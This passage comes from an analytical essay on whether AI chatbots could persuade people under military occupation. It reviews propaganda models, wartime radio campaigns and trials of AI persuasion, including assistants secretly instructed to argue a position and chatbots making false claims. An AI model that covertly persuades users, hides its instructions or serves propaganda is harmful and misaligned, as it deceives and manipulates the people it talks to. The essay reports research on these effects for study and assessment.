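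- θ is the probability that people give to the government being friendly before they hear anything. It serves as a measure of trust.
- β is the slant. If the government is friendly, the station always gives a reassuring report. If it is unfriendly, the station still gives the reassuring report with probability β. At β = 0 the station is honest, and at β = 1 its reports are worthless because they never change.
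- vR is the value to a person of reporting a bomb to a friendly government.
- c is the loss from reporting to an unfriendly one, so that reporting is then worth only vR − c. The rebels may retaliate, for instance, and nobody comes to help.
- vN is the value of staying silent when the government is unfriendly.
- n is the regret of staying silent when the government is friendly, so that silence is then worth vN − n.

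A listener who hears the reassuring report allows for the slant. The probability that the government really is friendly becomes

p = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)β)

The listener reports the bomb if doing so is worth at least as much as silence:

vR − (1 − p)c ≥ vN − pn

Putting the first expression into the second and solving for β gives the ceiling on slant:

β ≤ θ(vR − vN + n) / ((1 − θ)(c − (vR − vN)))

The formula applies when c is larger than vR − vN. Otherwise people would report even to an unfriendly government and would not need persuading.

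Suppose that vR equals vN, and that c and n are both 1. The ceiling on β is then θ / (1 − θ), which is about 0.43 if people give the government a 30 percent chance of being friendly, and about 0.11 if they give it a 10 percent chance. In the second case, an unfriendly government would have to admit that it is unfriendly about eight times out of nine. If it reassured people more often than about one time in nine, they would stop acting on its reassurances.

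This calculation uses the obedience condition alone, which concerns people who are already listening. The full model by Sonin and Wright also makes listening a choice, with a cost spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. With the same values, the share of people who tune in is θ − (1 − θ)β. At the ceiling this share is zero, because a report that is only just worth obeying is not worth any effort to hear. The expected number of reports is the share who listen multiplied by the chance of a reassuring broadcast, which works out at

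θ² − (1 − θ)²β²

This is highest when the slant, β, is zero, so the best policy in this example is complete honesty. Under that policy, an expected 9 percent of people report when trust is 0.3, but only 1 percent do when trust is 0.1. With other values, some slant can be best. For example, if n were 2 instead of 1, the best slant at a trust of 0.3 would be about 0.21.

The people in the model respond only to what they learn about the government from a message, and a vivid or well-timed message affects them no more than a dull one. Real listeners are less careful, so AI persuasion might achieve more than the model predicts. But the model still explains why a government that people hardly trust gains so little from its own radio station, even when the broadcasts are true.

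It also assumes that listeners know who is speaking and how slanted the message is. A hidden sender breaks that assumption. The β in the obedience condition is the slant that listeners perceive, and they may judge an apparent neighbour to be almost honest. Suppose trust in the government is 0.1 and people put the neighbour's slant at 0.05. After a reassuring message, they give the government a 69 percent chance of being friendly, and they report. But the neighbour may be a fake account that the occupier runs with a slant of 1, in which case the ceiling has no effect until people find out.

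Once people suspect that such accounts exist, they have to discount everyone who might be one. If a share s of apparent neighbours are fakes that always reassure, and the rest know the truth and tell it, a listener who cannot tell them apart faces an average slant of s. With trust at 0.1, people stop acting on what any of these neighbours say once they think that more than one in nine is fake. An occupier that floods a district with fake accounts could therefore destroy the trust in neighbours that it relies on, and lead people to ignore real warnings from real residents. Experience also limits what messages can achieve, because people can check some claims for themselves, as when a villager reports a bomb and soon finds out whether anybody comes to remove it.

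### Appeals to fighters

Deserting from an enemy force is a bigger step than giving a tip, because fighters have to abandon comrades who may kill them for it. Some appeals to desert have nevertheless worked. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), an insurgent group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in 1988, filled its ranks with abducted children. Uganda offered LRA members an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home, so two local radio stations began to reassure them. On air, parents told their children that they would be welcome, former fighters showed that they were alive and free, and announcers explained where and how to surrender. After a military offensive in 2008 scattered the LRA across the borderlands of three neighbouring countries, aid organizations and the United Nations helped to spread the broadcasts there.

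*The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018) tracked small areas from 2008 to 2015 as 19 stations began broadcasting appeals to leave the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). Hills and valleys block FM signals in ways that have little to do with the war, so the study could estimate the messages' effect by comparing areas with different reception. About 20 extra minutes of messages a day raised returns from the LRA by 1 percent and lowered deaths by 3 percent. More than an hour a day raised returns by 6 percent and lowered deaths by almost 15 percent. Abductions did not change, and looting increased, apparently because the shrinking group had to steal more to survive.

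The published version attributes 297 of the 2,073 recorded returns and about 1,151 fewer deaths to the broadcasts, according to the AEA's summary, *Rebel radio* (2020). The working paper had estimated 520 returns and more than 2,200 fewer deaths, so the totals depend a good deal on the method of estimation. Community radio is cheap, so even the lower figures are impressive.

Raw counts can greatly exaggerate the effect of these messages. In a survey of former fighters by Armand and colleagues, more than 95 percent had been exposed to the radio appeals, either directly or through other members of their group. An aid group that helped build the stations reported that 89 percent of returnees called the messages influential in their decision to escape. Yet by the published estimate, the radio caused only about one in seven returns. The other returnees would probably have come out anyway, including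 many who believed that the messages had influenced them.

The appeals had advantages that an occupier would often lack. Many listeners had never wanted to join the LRA, the speakers were often their own relatives, and the amnesty was real. In Afghanistan, surrender went worse for the Taliban foreign minister, Mullah Mutawakil. American forces had put his face on a leaflet next to bin Laden's, with both men shown as skulls on the back. About two months later, according to RAND, he gave himself up and offered to help reconcile other Taliban leaders. The Americans imprisoned him for two years, which gave any Taliban commander weighing a similar offer a reason for distrust that a leaflet was unlikely to overcome.

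South Vietnam ran a much larger programme, called Chieu Hoi or "Open Arms", from 1963. It offered amnesty to members of the communist Viet Cong, advertised this with leaflets and loudspeakers, and gave defectors care and job training. Charlie Company's *Chieu Hoi Program*, a page on a veterans' website, puts the total at almost 160,000 deserters and 11,200 weapons, yet calls the results "meager". That is about one weapon for every 14 people. Many of them may have been porters, part-time helpers or villagers with no gun to surrender. Others may have been too frightened to bring one. RAND notes that the Taliban in Afghanistan forgave men who got tired and went home, but treated handing over a weapon as treason.

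Psywarrior's *DAI DOAN KET*, from an enthusiasts' site on psychological operations, describes the typical defector as a farmer or labourer aged 15 to 25 with little or no schooling. Most had spent less than a year with the Viet Cong. If that is accurate, the programme attracted mainly people whose commitment was still shallow. Losing them could still hurt an insurgency, which needs recruits to stay. But the total of 160,000 covers everyone who left through the programme, including any who would have deserted anyway. The LRA study suggests that their number could be very large.

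The classic explanation of why such appeals usually fail comes from *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, sociologists who had worked on Allied psychological warfare. They concluded from interrogations of German prisoners that most German soldiers kept fighting out of attachment to the few men around them, and only secondarily out of political belief. Allied attacks on Nazi ideology therefore had little effect as long as a soldier's unit held together. Leaflets that promised decent treatment and explained how to surrender were more persuasive when his unit broke up, or when he was cut off and hungry.

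Prisoners are an unusual sample, and they may play down their politics in front of their captors. Still, the explanation fits the later cases well. The LRA broadcasts reached small, scattered bands and were mainly about safety and family. Unlike the cut-off soldier, a villager under occupation usually lives among relatives and neighbours whose good opinion matters every day. A message that changes one villager's mind does not remove the social pressure from everyone else.

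Researchers in north-eastern Nigeria played residents radio-style messages in which a respected local Muslim leader spoke about forgiveness. The messages made residents significantly more willing to take back former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Forgiveness Messaging Increases Willingness to Accept Former Boko Haram Fighters Returning Home*. An occupier could also look for speakers from the listeners' own community. In Afghanistan, however, the Taliban assassinated several mullahs who spoke out against them. AI could imitate such a leader's voice and manner without putting him at risk, but the message could lose its effect if he denied having said it.

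### Prior beliefs and backfire

Some messages fail because they offend people. American forces in Afghanistan dropped leaflets printed with verses from the Koran, so scripture landed in the dirt. They also dropped footballs decorated with the flags of coalition countries, including the Saudi flag, which carries the Islamic declaration of faith, so children playing with the balls would kick it. RAND describes both as failures of cultural understanding. An AI system with a decent knowledge of Islam would probably have caught both mistakes beforehand, and preventing such mistakes may be one of the more dependable ways it could help an occupier.

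An audience that understands a message but dislikes it is harder to persuade. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena and colleagues compared German districts with better and worse radio reception. Before 1933 the stations were hostile to the Nazis, and radio reduced the Nazi vote. Hitler's government then took over the airwaves, and the effect reversed within weeks. Later, the broadcasts brought the party new members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. But the propaganda worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong, and it backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

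Radio appears to have increased denunciations, which matters here because denouncing someone is a form of informing. However, the informers ran almost no risk, because the state had full control and their victims had no armed side to turn to for revenge. Most listeners were also hearing their own government, whereas a foreign army would have to build its standing with the population from nothing.

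Russian television in Ukraine is closer to the case of an outside power. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukraine's 2014 elections by comparing areas that happened to receive Russian broadcasts with similar areas that did not. Reception substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates, most of all among voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. The broadcasts persuaded far fewer voters with strong pro-Western views, and to some degree had the opposite effect on them.

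A message can also backfire when it reaches people it wasn't meant for. Sonin and Wright cite work by DellaVigna and colleagues on Serbian nationalist radio, which was intended for Serbs but stirred up ethnic hatred among Croats who could hear it across the border in Croatia.

An occupier could easily misread results like these, because an average doesn't show whose views changed. Suppose 30 percent of a town sympathizes with the occupier and 70 percent opposes it. A campaign raises support by 10 points among the sympathizers and lowers it by 2 points among the opponents. Average support rises by 1.6 points, so the campaign looks like a modest success. But the opponents include most of the people who feed and hide the fighters, and they are now slightly more hostile.

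Voting is also a poor proxy for behaviour under occupation, because a ballot is secret and carries almost no risk for the voter. The elections in Ukraine can show that broadcasts moved opinion along existing lines, but they provide no evidence that anyone took a risk because of what they saw on television. There is evidence of that kind from Garmser, perhaps because the request there cut across political loyalties.

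Personalization could in principle reduce the backfire. An occupier that knew which residents were sympathetic to it could send its political messages only to them. But it would then be reaching mainly the people the fighters hide from most carefully.

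## How far AI conversation moves opinions and actions

Unlike a leaflet or a radio broadcast, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Researchers have run large trials to measure how much conversations with chatbots change people's opinions and, more recently, their actions. Nearly all the participants lived in peaceful democracies, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to an occupied town.

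### How the trials work

In most of the trials, participants rate their agreement with a statement about a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages for around ten minutes with an AI model instructed to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group has no conversation or chats with an AI about something unrelated.

Researchers need the control group because answers drift when people rate the same statement twice. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among people the AI tried to persuade and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The effect is 12 points. Many papers call these percentage points, which readers can easily mistake for the percentage of participants who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 32 has shifted by 12 points but still disagrees.

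Participants usually sign up through a survey platform and receive a fee, which buys their attention. They can also answer honestly without worrying about who will see their answers. An occupier could not count on people's attention or on their honesty.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far, which tested 19 AI models on 707 British political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The preprint gives the number of participants as 76,977, but a summary of the version published in *Science* gives 42,357, so the larger number probably counts some people more than once.

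The average effect across everything they tested was 9.4 points. They also measured how much various changes to the AI added:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (freely available models) | 2.3 |
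| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The second model in the third row is a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both an occupier and the resistance could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

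Telling the model to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use any other style of argument. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and trades personal stories, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across styles, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Almost the opposite seemed to work in Afghanistan, where RAND gave its highest ratings to patient visits, gifts and discreet talks with elders.

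Only 81 percent of the claims were accurate overall. When models were instructed to use facts, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent for the newer GPT-4o and, in one of the experiments, from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5. A model seems to run short of true claims when it has to produce a great many. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

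British participants who discussed national policy with an AI for ten minutes had little chance to check its claims. Residents of an occupied town could check much more of what an AI told them, and one false report that the electricity is back on could discredit twenty true claims made alongside it.

### Why personalization adds so little

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry that AI will exploit individual weaknesses this way. They tested three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party, to train either the chatbot or the reward model that picked its replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any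 experiment.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that in the United States, messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the British trials. The British trials are probably the better guide on that point because they were much larger and found the advantage with two different models.

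Personalization may add little partly because a conversation already supplies much of it. A person who objects to a policy usually says why, and the AI can respond to that objection without any personal data. The trials therefore measured what personal data adds to a conversation, which is less than what tailoring adds to a leaflet. They also used only the sort of data a survey collects. An occupier may know that a man's brother is in its prison, and none of these trials tested the effect of such knowledge, which would probably work more as a threat or a bribe than as an argument.

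### Voters who have already chosen sides

People care more about who governs them than about most of those 707 issues. In a study published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. Waldron (2026) gives the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

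The same team also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, on which the parties were less divided. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). In the election trials, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts.

The shifts in opinion during the American election seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A Trump voter could warm somewhat to Harris and still vote for Trump. An occupier faces the same problem, since residents who think slightly better of its soldiers may keep helping the resistance.

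These results suggest that the effect shrinks as loyalties harden, from 15 points on the ballot measure to between 1.5 and 4 in an American presidential race. The comparison is imperfect because the countries and candidates also differed. But few loyalties are harder than those of people whose country a foreign army has seized, so the American election is the better basis for guessing the effect under occupation, though it probably overstates it.

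### AI against expert persuaders

An occupier already has people who can argue its case, so AI adds something only if it is more persuasive or much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

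| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters trained by practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place. This coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

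The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who disagreed with the statement at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of these opponents probably began near the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change sides, so this doesn't mean that half of committed opponents changed their minds.

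The AI's lead came from how much text it could produce. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

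This matters in places where many people cannot read well. A chatbot would have to talk to them, and 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. Speech would remove much of the advantage in speed. These trials used only text, so it is unclear whether speech would also remove the advantage in persuasion.

The patrol officer whom an AI might replace is not a world champion either, and often works through an interpreter. If only words mattered, the AI's lead over the officer could well be larger than 4.6 points. But the persuaders in these trials were all strangers who could offer only arguments, while the officer can also offer protection.

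### How long the effects last

After the conversation, opinions drift partway back. In the trials with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. Petrova reports that in the election trials about a third remained after some weeks.

The longest follow-up is from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

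Whether this matters to an occupier depends on what it wants. Acceptance has to last for years, so a shift that mostly disappears within ten months helps little unless new conversations keep renewing it. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them. Giving a tip takes only a few minutes, so an effect that lasts until the evening may be enough to get one.

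### From opinions to actions

An occupier cares about people's opinions mainly because they affect what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. In the first study, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral subject. In the second, they were 19.7 percentage points more likely.

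Opinions moved much less. In the second study, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

The comparison covered so few versions that it could easily have missed a modest correlation. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects, raising the share who signed by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Helping people plan how they would act, or asking for a small commitment and then a larger one, got more signatures. Most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, so it may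 be a poor guide to which systems would change behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not initially supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The AI seems to have got sympathizers to do something they already approved of. If this holds elsewhere, an occupier would get action mostly from residents who already wanted what it wanted.

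The AI had less effect on actions that took more effort. Participants in the first study could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organization, and the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks. This effect was no longer statistically significant without the data from one petition, about child poverty.

AI conversation had a clearer effect on donations. In the last part of the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

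A signature and a few pence are real actions, but neither puts anyone in danger. Of the things an occupier wants, they most resemble routine compliance, such as registering for rations or filling in a form, which an occupier can usually get without persuading anyone.

### AI labels and declared motives

There is only weak evidence that AI persuasion fails when people know a machine wrote the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points, with no significant difference between the groups, though older readers responded less favorably to the argument when it was labeled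 as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey of the field, mentions evidence that labels can reduce the effect.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence much more than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot, which they presented as outreach from a campaign. It moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label made little difference, probably because nearly everyone had realized they were talking to an AI anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and to hide that it was doing so. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much.

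People who had read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the motive from the effect of learning that the chatbot had been told to hide it. Learning about the concealment may have mattered a lot, because participants in Lin's election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and those in Canada and Poland still moved by about 10 points.

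### Would it work under occupation?

There appears to be no trial of AI persuasion among people living under occupation, at least among research preprints. The closest wartime case is *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, some of them from Gaza and the West Bank, took part in dialogues during active fighting. An AI model turned points of agreement into joint statements, which human experts reviewed and the participants voted on. The process was not meant to persuade the participants, who, as peacebuilders, had already decided to look for agreement.

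*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Wharton Kleinman, 2025) tested persuasion in Hebrew, partly through the messaging app Telegram, but its 200 participants discussed civil policy rather than the war. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) covers a subject closer to group identity. In three experiments with 1,358 people, including 250 in Kenya, short conversations raised support for refugees and for policies to help them, but hardly changed how people perceived refugees. Under occupation, a resident might similarly come to agree that a checkpoint is reasonable without thinking any better of the soldiers who run it.

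The biggest difference is the sender. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, learning the motive of an unknown British campaign halved the effect. Residents of an occupied town already know what the army's chatbot is for, and they may have lost relatives to that army, so the effect would probably fall by more than half. Sonin and Wright's ceiling on slant supports this, since people who barely trust a sender have little reason to act on what it tells them.

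An occupier could hide its role, and Stanford HAI's policy brief *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) gives some idea of what that might achieve. In the experiment it describes, some of the 8,221 American participants read articles from covert propaganda campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran, and others read articles on the same topics by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The AI's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and matched or beat them once people had edited the prompts and selected the best output. A hostile state can therefore persuade readers, at least on subjects such as sanctions and Syria that most Americans know only from the news, but people under occupation know the occupation at first hand.

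The trials differ from occupation just as sharply in the danger people face. In the invented contested district described earlier, 1,000 adults know something useful, the chance of reprisal is 20 percent, and 200 people inform. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate a difference of 6.8 points with 0.25 standard deviations, so their chatbot's full effect of 12.6 points is about 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose, very generously, that all 1,000 people talk to the chatbot and that it raises the benefit they see in informing by the same 0.47 standard deviations that it moved British opinions.

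| Invented contested district | Change in perceived benefit (SD) | Informers |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 200 |
| AI conversation, motive hidden | 0.47 | about 335 |
| AI conversation, motive known | 0.23 | about 265 |
| Motive known, after five to ten months of fading | 0.03 | about 210 |
| No message, risk of reprisal halved | 0 | 600 |

An increase from 200 to 265 informers would be valuable to any army, but no trial supports the assumption that opinions turn into informing at this rate, and the petition trials give some reason to doubt it. Even if the assumption holds, halving the risk of reprisal would add far more informers than the best conversation. The resistance could also cancel the gain by killing a few suspected informers, because in this example raising the risk of reprisal from 20 to about 22 percent would bring the number back to 200.

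The best argument on the other side also comes from the petition trials, where the AI got people to act without changing their opinions much. An occupier might therefore not need to be liked. A farmer who already wants a bomb removed may only need to know whom to call and what will happen next, and a chatbot can explain that at any hour. The results seem most likely to carry over to an occupation for requests like this, where the resident and the army want the same thing.

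An occupier would have trouble finding out whether its chatbot was working. British participants had no reason to fear the researchers, and part of the effect lasted for months, which suggests they weren't just being polite. But people chatting with an army that can arrest them have a strong reason to sound persuaded. Their ratings after the conversation would reflect fear as well as opinion, so the occupier would have to count tips and recovered bombs instead, as Sonin and Wright did at Garmser.

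## Reaching people who do not want to listen

In most trials of AI persuasion, researchers paid people to hold the conversation. An occupier that offers a persuasive chatbot has to wait for residents to use it and to raise a subject it can argue about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well AI persuasion works under those conditions. They built a general-purpose AI assistant with a hidden political purpose and let people talk to it about whatever they liked.

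### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use an AI assistant. Like ChatGPT, it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. People used it for about four weeks before the experiment began, so that it would be familiar when it started to argue with them.

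The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

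After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, even though UBI should have been an easy subject. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to jobs, money and automation, which people often discuss with an AI. Participants also earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues therefore changed the platform for all three groups. On 9 September they added an economics story to the daily news digest, and a week later they put suggested topics about the economy and personal finance on the home page. The share of the hidden-persuasion group that had come across UBI eventually rose to 60 percent. They estimate that reaching that many people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with the changes, UBI came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

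| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for or against $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument in one conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |

The hidden effect of 0.034 standard deviations was barely statistically significant, and the shift of one percentage point was not. The 21 points slightly overstate the effect, because Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the payment, so a supporter who moved to neutral counted as having changed sides.

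Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Even among people to whom the assistant argued its assigned side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no easier to persuade. Two sentences in passing seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

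An earlier test on the same platform better shows what hidden persuasion can do. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The two groups' opinions of social media then differed by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by nine weeks it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hidden persuasion worked here because the researchers had made sure that participants discussed the relevant subject.

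People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased or to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers. An occupier would not face that risk if it made its assistant compulsory.

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life, including the payments, the added topics and the choice of a subject on which opinions were weak. Persuasion was harder in other ways because the instruction was deliberately mild, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the hidden effect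 was so small. The experiment therefore cannot show how long either effect lasts.

The sign-up rate may matter more to an occupier than any of these. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited joined, although the invitation came from universities and offered money, and all the results come from people who had agreed to take part. The low rate is weak evidence of hostility to AI, because most people ignore emails from strangers.

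### Who would talk to an occupier's chatbot

Suppose that 5 percent of adults in an occupied town willingly hold one open conversation with the occupier's chatbot, and that it works as well on them as it did on the Americans. Opinion in the whole town then moves by

0.05 × 21 = 1.05 percentage points

That is about as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved. In a town of 100,000 adults, 5,000 would talk to the chatbot and 1,050 would change sides.

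Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that all 5,000 volunteers disagree with the occupier at the start. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against the participant's view, so the 21-point effect was measured only on people who disagreed with it. If four out of five volunteers already agree with the occupier, only 1,000 remain to be persuaded. At the same rate, 210 of them would change sides, and opinion in the town would move by a fifth of a point.

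The people who choose to talk to an occupying army's chatbot would probably be the least hostile people in town. Anyone who writes to it leaves a record with the army, and a neighbour who sees the screen may suspect them of collaborating. People who already work for the occupier have less to fear from that, and people who need a permit or a pension have a reason to accept the risk. A resident who hates the occupation has no reason to take it, except perhaps to feed the chatbot false information. Velez and colleagues note that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably those most engaged in politics, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

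A chatbot that reaches only sympathizers still has some value. As in the British petition trials, it might get them to act, for instance by registering, attending a meeting or applying for a job. It would help less with gathering intelligence, because sympathizers rarely know where fighters sleep.

A general assistant with a hidden instruction could reach people who would never knowingly talk to the army. How often it could argue for the occupier would depend on what they asked. On the American platform, 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion. The assistant would have more opportunities under occupation, where ordinary questions about water, identity papers or power cuts involve the occupier much more often, but frightened people may avoid asking them.

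### Control of the channels in occupied Ukraine

An occupier may be able to remove people's choice of whether to listen. Russia has gone a long way towards this in the parts of Ukraine it occupies, where, by Ukrainian figures, about 3.5 million people still live. LB.ua's *Russia Systematically Violates Human Rights in Occupied Ukrainian Territories* (2026) summarizes a Council of Europe report that describes a worsening human rights situation and notes that international organizations have no physical access. Outsiders get their information from residents who manage to get word out, from Russian decrees, and from Ukrainian agencies, which belong to one side in the war.

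Russia first took control of the network in occupied Ukraine. It has routed internet traffic there through its own systems since the early months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Telegram falters, communication with occupied Ukraine is breaking down*. A Ukrainian security specialist told the newspaper that only the routing changed, not the cables. Russian security services can see who contacts whom and when, even if encryption hides the words. People in three regions told Reporters Without Borders, for *In Russian-occupied Ukrainian territories, staying informed has become a clandestine act*, that residents also had to replace their Ukrainian SIM cards with Russian or local ones to stay reachable or use certain public services.

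The occupation authorities also restricted television. In September 2025, the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Zaporizhzhia banned "unlicensed" satellite equipment, which can pick up Ukrainian channels, and endorsed a provider that carries only pro-Russian ones. Residents told the UN human rights office, OHCHR, that officials had come to their homes and ordered them to take down their receivers.

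Russian outlets filled the space this left. ZaMedia, a holding company that the Russian entrepreneur Alexander Malkevich set up in 2022, runs news websites, and the state broadcaster VGTRK opened an office in Donetsk. *Now we will live to the fullest!* (Sapolovych, Riaboshtan and Iliuk, 2022) identified 88 new Russian-run Telegram channels for towns that Russia had occupied or meant to occupy. One was for Berezan, near Kyiv, which Russian troops never took. The writers posed as locals but made mistakes a local would not make, such as using the Russian word for Easter bread. AI could correct such errors but could not supply readers, and some of the channels may have had few. The channel for Berdyansk abruptly gained subscribers on a night in March 2022 when the city had no mobile service, which suggests that many of them were fake.

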